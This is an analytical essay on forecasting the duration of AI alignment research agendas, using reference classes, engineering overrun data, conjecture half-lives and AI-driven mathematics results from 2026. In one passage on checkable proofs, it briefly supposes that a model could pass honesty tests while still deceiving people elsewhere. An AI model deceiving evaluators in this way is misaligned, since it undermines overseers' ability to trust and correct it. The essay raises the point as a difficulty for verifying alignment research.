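Choosing a reference class is also difficult because one case can belong to several classes that give different probabilities. This is called the reference-class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, repeat a philosopher's puzzle about a rodeo that 1,000 people attended and only 10 paid for. Ten of the crowd were former Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout. The chance that he paid is 1% based on the whole crowd, 90% based on the Scouts and 67% based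 on the Canadians.

The totals happen to reveal the overlap. Nine Scouts and two Canadians would make eleven people, but only ten paid, so someone must belong to both groups, and only Alfred does. A planner with an alignment agenda has no such totals to check.

The agenda will probably involve writing code, so it belongs with software projects. The Oxford Global Projects figures for IT would give it an even chance of a result within eight years and a four-in-five chance within thirteen. But the agenda also includes questions that nobody has answered, so it belongs equally with unsolved theory problems, some of which remain unsolved after the people who first worked on them have died. It is also part of a new field, which puts it among the young sciences. A science doesn't finish, so that class gives no finishing date, although a historian could ask how long chemistry took to settle on its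 basic methods. None of these three classes contains the others, so the planner can't just choose the narrowest.

The philosopher Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the reference-class problem affect people who treat probability as a degree of belief, a physical tendency or a logical relation, as well as those who define it as a frequency in some class. This gives the planner a reason to distrust the choice of "software projects", but it is also the best reply to anyone who would keep the researcher's own figure, because the inside view has the same problem in a less visible form. A researcher who allows two years for a proof presumably has some earlier proofs in mind, and could have thought of others.

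Roth and Tolbert show that the reference class problem becomes manageable when someone makes many forecasts. Suppose a hospital has two models for predicting which patients will return within twelve weeks. Both are right on average for every group the hospital has checked, but for 500 particular patients, one model predicts that 60% will return and the other predicts 30%. Those 500 patients are themselves a reference class. If 35% of them return, the first model was badly wrong about that group, and the hospital can correct it. Repeating this procedure leaves two models that seldom differ by much.

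A funder with outcomes for hundreds of research projects could test "software" against "theory" in this way. But Roth and Tolbert accept that the method can't settle a single forecast, so it won't help a planner who has one agenda and no outcomes yet.

In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010) wrote that past cases used for a prediction should be as similar to the new case as they are to each other, as when someone draws another ball from a barrel after seeing many balls come out of it. Homework meets this condition. If a student planned to finish each of the last three assignments nine or ten days early but finished each only one or two days early, it is easy to predict when the student will finish the next one.

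Yudkowsky thought that when cases differ more, people tend to pick the reference class that supports what they already believe, and their opponents respond with another. He called this "reference class tennis". His example was the singularity, the idea that self-improving machines will suddenly transform the world. One writer had grouped it with prophecies of a new world, which he said had never come true. The economist Robin Hanson had grouped it with the arrival of farming and industry, and predicted an economy that would double in size every week or two.

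Hanson replied in the comments that the two views differ in degree, and that people should compare how reliable different abstractions have been. Another commenter cited the political psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that simple statistical models generally beat experts on foreign affairs, a subject much less orderly than homework. Yudkowsky said he would distrust such models if somebody had built them after the events. The most important reply for the planner came from a reader who argued that if there is too little data for a reference class, there is probably too little for any other method.

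Yudkowsky's alternative was to reason about causes and accept "weak, vague predictions". Five years earlier, in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), he had written that nobody could reliably predict when AI would arrive. A planner who applies this standard to alignment should reject the researcher's eight-year estimate as well as the twelve-year forecast.

In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), an essay about forecasting AI, Daniel Kokotajlo complained that people had come to use "outside view" for many different things, including expert surveys, trend lines and a general distrust of strange ideas. He wanted them to name the method instead. He held that reference class forecasting requires a sizeable sample of closely similar cases, and that anything looser is an analogy.

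One of Kokotajlo's examples is almost exactly the planner's correction. A forecaster feels that things usually take longer than people expect, so he doubles his estimate, while admitting that he should look for data. Kokotajlo lists this as bias correction. He accepts that it may be reasonable but objects to calling it an outside view, because the forecaster chose its size by intuition. By that reasoning, adding half to an alignment estimate is an educated guess, which looks better supported than it is because it is close to some average overruns for dams and software.

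A critical reviewer answered that people misuse many good words, and that asking what someone means is better than banning the term. Another reader still found it useful to distinguish between reasoning based on patterns and reasoning based on mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the reviewer's milder advice very sensible, though he stood by his own version. The reviewer has a good case for keeping the phrase, but even if that case succeeds, the data on research would still be missing.

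### Finishing early

A multiplier above 1 moves every date later, so it leaves out the chance that somebody has an unexpected idea and reaches the goal early. Supporters could answer that the planner should use the whole range of past ratios instead of one multiplier. That range includes good outcomes, since 14% of the 258 transport projects in the sample cost no more than their estimates.

An engineering team that finishes early has usually done most of the planned work faster than expected, whereas a researcher may find that the remaining work is unnecessary. Suppose a new proof, which could come from a rival team, replaces the last six years of experiments in an eight-year agenda. The ratio of actual to planned time is then 0.25, and it is hard to imagine a railway opening in a quarter of its planned time.

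How often good ideas make research finish early is much less clear than how often projects run late. One reader of *Planning Fallacy* gave the example of Thomas Jefferson, who supposedly expected the settlement of the American West to take 1,000 years, about 20 times as long as it took. The anecdote is unsourced and concerns migration rather than research. Researchers may also have already counted on good ideas in their plans. If they plan to find a method in year three, they need an insight just to stay on schedule, and they would finish early only if they had an idea that went beyond the plan.

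Even a small chance of early success can make a single forecast date misleading. Suppose a research agenda has a 10% chance of a breakthrough in year three, a 40% chance of succeeding by the planned route in year twelve, and a 50% chance of never succeeding. The average time to success, among the cases that succeed, is (0.1 × 3 + 0.4 × 12) ÷ 0.5 = 10.2 years, even though the agenda has no chance of succeeding in year ten.

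## The case for using the record of open problems instead

A planner who accepts these objections can still take an outside view by using problems that nobody knew how to solve when they were first posed. A record of such problems includes those still open, so the planner can use it to estimate the chance of a result as well as the time it takes. Mathematics probably has the best record of this kind, because a conjecture (a precise statement proposed as true without proof) usually has a known date of origin, and mathematicians mostly agree on when it has been settled.

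### A half-life of about a century

The main dataset comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) describes how the group collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when each was proposed and resolved, and updated the list in 2020. Bergal gives the number of conjectures only in a linked spreadsheet, but warns that "the latter hundred years contains few data points". The group then estimated the share of conjectures still open at each age, using a standard method that also includes the unresolved ones.

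The estimates closely follow an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, which Bergal rounds to about 100. With a half-life of 100 years, half of the conjectures are still open after a century, a quarter after two centuries and an eighth after three. For a half-life of H years:

share still open after t years = 2^(−t/H)

The chance that someone resolves an open conjecture in the next s years is then 1 − 2^(−s/H), however long it has been open. With H = 100, this is about 0.7% for one year and 6.7% for ten. With H = 117, it is 0.6% and 5.8%.

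The hazard rate, meaning the chance of solving a still-unsolved problem in a given year, is therefore constant, and years already spent on the problem do not bring success nearer. Similarly, after 20 rolls of a die without a six, the chance of a six on the next roll is still one in six. By contrast, each year of work on a railway leaves less to build, and three years into a four-year project most of the track is down.

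Suppose the planner's eight-year agenda has run for six years without a result. Multiplying the original estimate by 1.5 gives twelve years, which leaves six to go. Based on the conjecture record, the chance of a result in those six years is about 4%, the same as in the first six. For a new agenda, moving the deadline from eight years to twelve raises the chance of a result only from 5.4% to 8.0%, and reaching an 80% chance would take about 232 years.

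A constant rate of solution across the whole list does not mean that work on any one conjecture is wasted. Mathematicians may solve the easier conjectures first, which would lower the rate among the older ones. Better methods and a larger profession would raise it, and these effects could roughly cancel out.

Even 6.7% may be too high for an agenda that needs a positive answer, because disproving a conjecture also resolves it. Wantzel settled the question of trisecting angles by proving that the general compass-and-straightedge method geometers wanted does not exist. A proof that a proposed alignment method could never work would be useful, but the agenda would still have failed.

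The Millennium Prize Problems provide a rough check on Bergal's rate. The Clay Mathematics Institute named these seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each solution. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that mathematicians had solved only the Poincaré conjecture before the AI results of autumn 2026. That is one solution in about 160 problem-years, or 0.6% a year. This is close to Bergal's rate, but a single solution is very little evidence, and the Wikipedia list probably includes some of the same problems.

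### Which way the biases run

Bergal acknowledges that the sample may be biased. If people are more likely to remember an old conjecture that somebody solved, the list is missing forgotten unsolved conjectures and the true half-life is longer than estimated. But especially hard conjectures may also be better known. Questions answered within a month seldom get Wikipedia pages, and leaving them out makes the half-life look too long.

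A list that depends less on fame gives some idea of the net effect. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems, and in 2023 Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, started a website to catalogue them. In August 2026 the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). If the typical problem was about 50 years old, those totals imply a half-life of about 56 years. The age is a guess, and AI systems had solved some of the problems by then. Still, the estimate suggests that the conjecture study is somewhat too pessimistic about less famous problems.

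Bergal does not discuss effort, which may matter more than fame. The study counts calendar years, including decades when hardly anyone may have worked on a conjecture. Extra attention can probably raise the rate a good deal. Between January 2024 and August 2025, before AI systems began solving Erdős problems, 111 of them went from open to solved on Bloom's website. If about 650 were open at the time, that is roughly 10% a year. The true rate was lower, because some of the solutions were already years old when the website listed them.

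If the hazard rate is proportional to effort, ten times as many people would raise the chance of a solution within ten years from 6.7% to 50%. If they duplicate much of each other's work and only triple the rate, the chance would rise to 19%. A full-time alignment team might have better odds than the conjecture record suggests, but nobody can work out how much better without data on effort.

### How far alignment resembles a conjecture

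Bergal claims only that the data may help with open theoretical problems in AI to the extent that these resemble mathematical ones. Alignment has a much shorter history than most famous conjectures, so some of its questions may be easy but never seriously tried, whereas a conjecture that mathematicians have failed to prove or disprove for a century is clearly hard. The field's workforce is also growing, which should, over time, raise the chance of solving an open problem in a given year. An average over past centuries would not reflect that increase.

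The goal of making AI systems follow their developers' aims can also be partly met, whereas the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is either true or false. A method that works in most situations might be good enough for some uses, even if it falls short of a general solution. This makes some kind of success more likely.

However, a conjecture is already a well-posed question, while alignment researchers often still have to work out what to prove or measure. An article in Physics World argues that posing problems takes a broader set of skills than solving them. The conjecture study starts counting only once somebody has stated the problem, so it leaves out the time a field spends finding the right question.

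The conjecture record is thus a better guide to a well-posed theoretical question within an agenda than to the whole agenda. A planner could use it for a theorem that the rest of the work depends on.

### What changed in 2026

Applying the old half-life to new work assumes that the hazard rate will stay the same. In 2026, AI systems made that assumption untenable for at least some of mathematics.

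At first, some apparent breakthroughs turned out to be old results. On Christmas Day 2025, a student named Kevin Barreto posted what he believed was the first fully autonomous AI solution to an open Erdős problem. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had published an answer in 1977. Ten days later, Barreto and his friend Liam Price used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro to solve a different problem, and nobody could find an earlier proof.

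In May 2026, a Google DeepMind team reported that its system had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), counting more strictly in *FrontierMath Erdős*, found that the nine results came from seven problems and that the system had unambiguously resolved four of them. They add that many of the Erdős problems AI systems had solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. They make an exception for a few famous ones, including the unit distance conjecture of 1946, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026.

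A success rate is hard to work out from announcements like these. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not." They therefore fixed a list of problems in advance for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Bloom chose 68 open problems in August 2026 for their interest and difficulty. Five models each had one attempt at every problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A solution counted only if it passed a check in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof.

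OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes further attempts with Astra, mostly on larger budgets, that brought its total to five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. The Lean requirement may hide some mathematical ability, because translating a proof into Lean can take far more work than writing it in ordinary prose. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

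By 29 October, the count had risen to 17 of the 68, including solutions from outside the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page. With a half-life of 100 years, the expected number of solutions in three months would have been about 0.1. The observed pace corresponds to a half-life of about seven months. Bloom chose the problems before anyone had solved them, so the difference cannot be due to choosing them in hindsight. But the easiest problems probably fell first, so the pace may not last.

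Many of the 17 solutions came from a single OpenAI release on 6 October, which contained 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results from an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. That is roughly one group of results for every eleven problems, and some groups contain only partial progress.

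Mathematicians have not finished checking the manuscripts. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof by late November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three papers after experts found a significant error, and corrected others whose flaws had invalidated their conclusions. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

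Even a Lean proof can leave some confusion. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that the Lean code did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

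The Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of these problems, was solved in November. In August, Anthropic had reported that its model Claude failed to resolve the hypothesis but improved a related result. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof he had found with Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean. The organisations that maintain Lean and its main mathematical library certified the statement and the proof the next day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

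AI may have brought the result forward by less than the 167-year wait suggests. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shared with other mathematicians months earlier. Mathematicians are still checking that draft.

Nobody yet fully understands Alpöge's proof. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue that a proof has to give people insight, and that the AI proofs have not. That objection matters little for forecasting when mathematicians will know whether a conjecture is true. It would matter more for an alignment agenda that aims to explain how AI systems work.

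### Forecasting with a changing rate

The pre-2025 record shows how quickly people solved problems without capable AI systems. To forecast the next ten years, a planner also has to estimate how much AI will raise the hazard rate. The table starts from the old half-life of 100 years and applies each increase for the whole decade.

| Hazard rate | Half-life | Chance of a resolution within ten years |
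|---|---|---|
| Same as the old record | 100 years | 6.7% |
| 3 times as high | 33 years | 19% |
| 10 times as high | 10 years | 50% |
| 30 times as high | 3.3 years | 88% |
| 100 times as high | 1 year | 99.9% |

The choice between these rows matters far more than whether the old half-life was 100 years or 117. For Bloom's 68 problems, the rate in autumn 2026 was more than 100 times the old one. But Erdős problems are a favourable test for language models, because most are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where the models have done better than in other areas of mathematics. Companies also had a strong incentive to spend money on these problems.

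Expert judgment was not obviously a better guide than the old record. In October, OpenAI's model proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said he had never thought he would see even that in his lifetime (Hindustan Times, *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, 2026).

The old rate could still serve as a cautious estimate for a well-posed question that people and AI systems keep working on, but it should not be the only estimate. A planner who used it alone in August 2026 would have given the Riemann hypothesis about one chance in 580 of being resolved within three months.

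### Why checkable proofs may speed up more

Mathematicians can use an unreliable model because a proof checker rejects its mistakes. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's attempts at a problem is correct. A perfect checker would reject the other 999 and leave the right answer. If the checker let through 1% of the wrong attempts, it would accept about ten wrong answers along with the right one, so an accepted answer would have only about a 9% chance of being correct. A person who needed a day to check each attempt would take almost three years to check all 1,000.

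AI systems are also getting faster at putting proofs into a form that a computer can check. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that a group of AI agents had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly newsletter on mathematics and AI, reported that by November the company said the same job took 30 hours.

Much of alignment research has no comparable checker. A researcher can prove a theorem about a simplified AI system and verify the proof in Lean, but someone still has to judge whether the theorem describes what people want from a real system. If a team claims that a training method makes a model honest, reviewers have to design tests, and the model might pass them but still deceive people in other situations. AI systems could therefore produce proposals much faster than reviewers could tell which ones work.

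A planner could therefore use different rates for different parts of an agenda. A tenfold increase might be reasonable for a question that a formal proof would settle, while work that depends on slow experiments or expert judgment might stay much closer to the old rate. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that the ability to solve problems like the Riemann hypothesis does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. In that case, the Erdős results would be a poor guide to how much AI will speed up the rest of an alignment agenda.

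## Whether overruns grow as projects become more novel

If overruns grow steadily with novelty, a planner could measure the trend among engineering projects and extend it to research. The argument that engineering overrun ratios are a minimum for research also depends on this trend. Most dams and payroll systems use established methods, so they are of little use for measuring it. Weapons, first-of-a-kind chemical plants and new industrial products are more useful because their designers often had to make something work for the first time.

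### The cost of military systems

An early and influential set of figures comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. Marshall and Meckling (1962), in *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development*, studied the average cost of producing one unit of 22 aircraft and missiles, leaving out the cost of developing the design. They divided the latest available figure by the earliest, so a factor of 3 means the expected cost had tripled. Some of the latest figures were actual costs, while others were still estimates because the programme was unfinished or the military had cancelled it.

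Before adjustment, the latest cost estimates averaged 6.5 times the earliest, and one missile's reached 57.6 times. Much of this increase arose because the military usually bought fewer units than planned, and a shorter production run makes each unit more expensive. It bought fewer largely because the units cost more than expected. Two analysts separately adjusted the figures for order size and inflation, and got averages of 3.2 and 2.4. Marshall and Meckling write that the latest estimates still exceeded the earliest by 240 to 300%, but factors of 2.4 and 3.2 mean increases of 140% and 220%.

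Technical experts also rated how large an advance each system attempted:

| Technical advance | Systems | Mean factor, first set | Mean factor, second set | Range across both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.0 |
| Medium | 6 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.6 to 2.8 |
| Large | 10 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 0.8 to 14.7 |

The average factor rises only slightly from small to medium advances, then at least doubles for large ones. But the individual results overlap a good deal. Four of the ten systems that attempted large advances had factors of 1.2 or less in both sets, below the average for small advances. For three of those four, the earliest available estimate came from fairly late in the programme, when the engineers knew much more about the design. Without those three, the average for large advances rises to 6.7 in the first set and 4.4 in the second.

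Hindsight may have strengthened the pattern. Marshall and Meckling don't say whether the experts knew how much each system's cost had risen, and an expert who knew that a missile had gone badly might have rated it as more ambitious. Comparing types of equipment avoids this problem. Cargo and tanker aircraft, which mostly used existing engines and often existing airframes, had an average factor of 1.2. Missiles, which needed computers to guide them without a pilot, averaged 6.4 in one set and 4.1 in the other.

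Even this comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Some of the cargo aircraft had commercial substitutes, so the military developed them only if they cost roughly as much as the substitutes. A cargo aircraft whose expected cost had risen sixfold would probably never have entered the sample.

Contractors also had good reason to bid low, because the military usually reimbursed their costs. This could explain part of the average overrun, but it explains the difference in overruns between cargo aircraft and missiles only if contractors understated costs more for the more ambitious systems. They may well have done so, since a low bid is harder to challenge when nobody has built anything similar.

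All of these factors are for production costs. A research agenda is more like development than production, but Marshall and Meckling give no figures for development costs. They say only that these followed much the same pattern.

### First-of-a-kind chemical plants

A later RAND study, *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981), has better data on how novelty raises costs. It covers 44 chemical, oil and mineral-processing plants in the United States and Canada. The researchers obtained 106 usable cost estimates for 40 of the plants and removed the effects of inflation, strikes, bad weather, new regulations and changes in what the owner wanted the plant to produce.

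They report each estimate as a share of the actual cost, so dividing 1 by that share gives an overrun ratio. The last column shows the range within one standard deviation of the average, converted to overrun ratios.

| Stage of the estimate | Estimates | Average share of actual cost | Overrun ratio at that share | Spread of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (during research and development) | 7 | 49% | 2.0 | 1.4 to 3.7 |
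| 2 | 18 | 62% | 1.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 78% | 1.3 | 1.1 to 1.6 |
| 4 | 27 | 83% | 1.2 | 1.1 to 1.4 |
| 5 (detailed engineering complete) | 24 | 93% | 1.1 | 1.0 to 1.2 |

The converted ratios are somewhat lower than the true averages. If one estimate is 25% of the actual cost and another is 75%, the average share is 50%, which converts to a ratio of 2. But the two ratios are 4 and 1.33, and their average is 2.67.

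A plant's cost estimate therefore became much more accurate as its engineers learned more. Novelty had a separate effect. The best measure of it was the share of a plant's estimated cost that would go on technology not yet proven in commercial use. Merrow and colleagues fitted this equation:

estimate ÷ actual = 1.122 − 0.0030N − 0.0213I − 0.0114C + 0.0011S − kP

N is the percentage of the cost in unproven technology, and C is the number of process steps. The variable I is a rating from 0 to 5 of problems with impurities during development, and S is a score from 0 to 100 for how much the estimate included. P ranges from 2, for a fully engineered plant on a well-studied site, to 8, for a plant with no site and no engineering. The coefficient k is 0.064 while the process is still in research and development, and 0.040 afterwards.

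For a process past the research stage, with the other variables at their averages, the equation gives an overrun ratio of 1.12 for a plant with no unproven technology and 1.67 for a plant that uses only unproven technology. The ratio is 4.1 if that second plant's process is still in research and there is no site or engineering work yet. The 4.1 is an extrapolation, since the average estimate had only 29% of its cost in unproven technology and only seven estimates came from the earliest stage.

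The equation explains 83% of the variation in the accuracy of the estimates. This is a good reason to adjust a correction to a project's novelty and maturity instead of applying the same multiplier to every project. But Merrow and colleagues tried many variables and tested the equation on the same plants they had used to fit it, which tends to make an equation look more accurate than it is. They advise firms to fit a similar equation to their own past projects before relying on it.

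With new technology, costs rise above early estimates partly because an estimator can't include a component that nobody yet knows the plant will need. Engineers may later discover that a process needs an extra cleaning step, or a more expensive alloy to withstand higher pressures. Merrow and colleagues add that missing details leave room for wishful thinking, because the estimator can choose the most convenient assumption.

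For novelty to raise the overrun ratio, forecasters must also fail to allow for it. Merrow's *The Successful Management of New Technology Projects* (2024) draws on a database of almost 1,300 industrial projects with some new technology. It reports that each new process step adds an average of 3.1% to the cost overrun, but that firms raise their contingency (the reserve for unexpected costs) by only 0.3%, roughly a tenth of the extra cost. Merrow believes that project teams understand the risk and that company politics keeps the contingency low. If so, an alignment researcher giving a private estimate might allow for more of the risk.

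The effect of 3.1% per step looks small next to RAND's figures. The main reason is probably that Merrow measures from the estimate at full funding, when engineers have usually settled most of the design. Only about 4% of his projects are highly innovative, and about half have no new steps but combine proven steps for the first time.

The effect also depends on who does the work. Each new step adds about 11% in oil refining and much less in chemicals. Merrow explains that refiners innovate so rarely that they lose the necessary expertise, while chemical companies are generally better at developing new technology. Two projects equally new to the world could therefore have different overruns. Marshall and Meckling similarly predicted that the cost factors for second-generation missiles would be closer to those for fighters and bombers.

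### Delays

The planner's question about an eight-year agenda concerns time, for which there is much less evidence. Marshall and Meckling had schedule data for only ten of their 22 systems. For each, they divided the time it took to enter service by an early prediction. These ratios averaged 1.5 and ranged from 1.1 to 2.5, and the average delay was two years. Together, the ratios and delays imply that the original schedules were roughly two to six years long.

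An average of 1.5 would turn the planner's eight years into twelve, the correction the planner already had in mind. Across the ten systems, the smallest and largest proportional overruns would give a range from just under nine years to twenty.

Marshall and Meckling write that schedule estimates, like cost estimates, were more accurate for less ambitious projects. Their schedule table doesn't support this, because it doesn't show which of the ten systems attempted small or large advances. Twelve of the 22 systems attempted small or medium advances, so the ten might not include any large ones. Their data therefore show the steep rise with novelty only for cost overruns.

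The averages for conventional projects give some reason to doubt this. The mean schedule ratio was 1.55 for the 1,471 IT projects and 1.44 for large dams, almost the same as for these military systems. However, the military cost factors of 2.4 and 3.2 are well above the mean cost ratios of 1.27 for the IT projects and 1.96 for the dams. The comparison is rough because the studies measured overruns differently, but it suggests that delays grow less with novelty than costs do.

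Merrow found no apparent link between new technology and either schedule slip or the time taken to carry out a project. He thinks this is because companies treat projects with new technology as urgent and give them plenty of resources. Almost half of the projects with significantly new technology were allowed to spend more money to finish sooner, compared with about 30% of projects overall.

That explanation would limit how far the result applies to research. A company can speed up construction by paying for overtime or a second crew, but it is much harder to buy a new idea on schedule. However, urgency may not fully explain the result. More than half of the projects with significantly new technology had no such permission, and if novelty had a large effect on schedules, we would expect to see some sign of it in those projects.

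Where the measurement starts probably matters too. Merrow describes a project that planned to use wind power to make hydrogen and then convert it into a chemical that is easier to transport. Late in the planning, the team realised that it didn't know whether the conversion plant could slow down quickly when the wind dropped. If the plant couldn't, the project would need very expensive backup power or a different design. This question delayed completing the plans by over six months, even though the data to answer it already existed outside the team. An overrun ratio measured from the final approval would miss that delay, because the team would have set the schedule after answering the question.

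Research and development time also varied widely among the pioneer plants. It averaged 25 months, about the same as construction, but ranged from zero to 170 months, while the longest construction period was 53 months. Some of the variation arose because standard plants needed no research. These figures are durations, not overruns, but they suggest that much of the uncertainty about time falls before the period that many engineering overrun ratios cover.

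Funders of research usually approve an agenda before anyone has answered its hardest questions, so the time needed to answer them counts towards the overrun ratio. This is a better reason than any trend in the engineering schedules to expect longer delays in research, although we can't use it to estimate how much longer.

### Industrial laboratories

Studies of industrial laboratories come somewhat closer to research, since many of their estimates date from the start of development. But there are fewer of these studies than the number of citations might suggest. The summary of Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971), in *Overruns and Errors in Estimating Development Cost, Time, and Outcome*, gives an average cost ratio of 4.2 for large technical advances and 1.3 for small ones. These ratios come from the same RAND data on 22 military systems that Marshall and Meckling used, and 4.2 is the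 midpoint of their 5.0 and 3.4, so the ratios are not evidence from a second study.

Mansfield's team also collected data from two drug companies, one selling prescription medicines and the other over-the-counter medicines. Mansfield (1996), in *Estimating Social and Private Returns from Innovations*, later recalled that actual cost and time exceeded the initial estimates in more than 80% of the prescription company's projects. This second-hand figure doesn't measure the size of the overruns, because a project that ran a week late counts the same as one that ran five years late. For comparison, eight in ten large dams also finished late.

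The drug data are old, but the few research executives Mansfield asked in the 1990s thought forecasting hadn't changed much since the 1960s and 1970s. Many felt it had become worse because laboratories had cut staff. Thomas (1971), in *Some Evidence on the Accuracy of Forecasts for R & D Projects*, described the limited evidence of the time as suggesting that cost estimates were extremely inaccurate.

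In *Characteristics and Implications of Forecasting Errors in the Selection of R&D Projects*, Meadows and Marquis (1968) used data on 144 projects, including failed ones, from five commercial laboratories. In one chemical laboratory, actual costs averaged 2.2 times the estimate when the laboratory's own staff had suggested the idea, 2.0 times when the marketing department had, and about 1.3 times when customers had.

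Meadows and Marquis think these differences probably reflect the size of the technical advance. Customers tend to request changes to existing products, while laboratory staff suggest harder problems. That fits the military pattern, but they didn't measure the advance itself. Staff may also underestimate the cost of their own ideas because they want the company to approve the work. Both explanations could apply to an alignment researcher seeking funds for their own agenda.

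Their result on how well estimates predicted actual costs matters more for a single forecast. In the laboratory with the most accurate initial estimates, those estimates explained only 25% of the variance in actual costs, even after Meadows and Marquis corrected them with the best-fitting linear formula. That formula could both multiply each estimate and add a fixed amount, which removes any constant bias, so a simple multiplier could not have done better on the same projects. Explaining 25% of the variance reduces the typical error by only about 13% compared with predicting the average cost every time.

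### Extending the trend to research

More novel projects have larger cost overruns on average in the military data, the chemical plants and the laboratory projects, although each source has its own weaknesses. A planner who extends this trend to open-ended research has to assume that it continues beyond the most novel projects in these samples.

Marshall and Meckling studied only what they called operational development, which turns ideas or components that have already passed experimental tests into useful equipment. This category included designing a jet aircraft but not inventing the first jet engine. They left out basic research and exploratory development to keep the study manageable, and they say in a footnote that this was not because they considered such work less uncertain. Even the systems with "large" advances therefore started from something that had worked in a test.

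Their ratings also have no numerical scale. A planner can say that a new theory of how AI systems form goals is more novel than a 1950s missile, but not whether it is twice or fifty times as novel. Without that, the planner can't tell how far to extend the trend in overruns.

The chemical plant equation does have a scale for novelty, but the scale stops at 100% unproven technology. An entirely new plant and an agenda for solving alignment might both score 100, although the plant's designers know which product they want and have usually made some of it in a laboratory. More extreme values of the other variables soon produce impossible predictions. For an entirely new plant with 20 process steps, severe impurity problems and the lowest scores for definition and inclusiveness, the equation predicts an estimate slightly below 0% of the actual cost. A linear equation can fit the plants that firms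 have built and still be useless for projects very unlike them.

Novelty can also worsen a project's result instead of delaying it. Merrow and colleagues had production data for 43 plants. In the second six months after start-up, 22 of them produced less than 85% of their planned capacity, the usual minimum goal, and 23% produced less than half. New technology was one of the main predictors of poor performance. Such a plant could open on time and on budget, with an overrun ratio of 1, and still fail commercially.

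In weapons projects, the military seldom accepted much worse performance than it had specified, so technical problems mostly led to higher costs and longer delays. Researchers who get stuck can often settle for a weaker result. Their overrun ratio may then be lower than a missile project's, even though they achieved less of what they planned. A steady trend in cost overruns would not show how often this happens, and it would be even less useful for judging research agendas whose goal is impossible.

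Even within engineering, overrun factors vary too much for a multiplier to be reliable for a single project. If a planner had multiplied the early estimate for each of the ten large-advance military systems by 5.0, the average factor in the first set, the correction would have been right on average. But the latest cost of one missile would have been almost three times its corrected estimate, and the latest costs of four systems would have been less than a quarter of theirs.

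Overruns also become harder to predict as projects become more novel. The chemical plant equation predicts the estimate's share of actual cost, with a typical error of about 0.083. That error gives an overrun ratio between about 1.0 and 1.2 for an average plant with no unproven technology, but between roughly 3.1 and 6.3 for the entirely new plant whose process is still in research.

A planner could respond by giving the researcher's estimate less weight, as Kahneman and Tversky recommend. Explaining 25% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. If time estimates correlated about that strongly with outcomes, and varied about as much, the best forecast would be halfway between the estimate and the average for similar projects. If that average were twelve years, estimates of four and sixteen years would become forecasts of eight and fourteen. This method needs an average for similar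 research agendas, which none of these engineering and product-development studies can provide.

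## How abandoned efforts distort the figures

Suppose somebody compiled the missing record of several hundred research agendas, with each researcher's original forecast and the outcome. Some agendas would have succeeded, some would still be running, and researchers would have abandoned the rest. Anyone calculating the average overrun would have to decide how to treat the agendas with no result. The big IT studies mostly left out terminated projects. Doing the same for research could exclude most of the agendas.

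### Ten agendas

Imagine ten agendas that start in the same year, each with a forecast of four years. An observer follows them for ten years.

| Outcome | Agendas | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 3 | 4, 6 and 8 |
| Abandoned | 4 | 3, 5, 5 and 7 |
| Still running when observation stops | 3 | 10 |

The three successful agendas took six years on average, so their overrun ratio is 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5. A planner who applied this ratio to an eleventh agenda with a four-year forecast would expect a result in year six. But only two of the ten agendas had succeeded by then, so the chance of success by year six, based on this record, is 20%.

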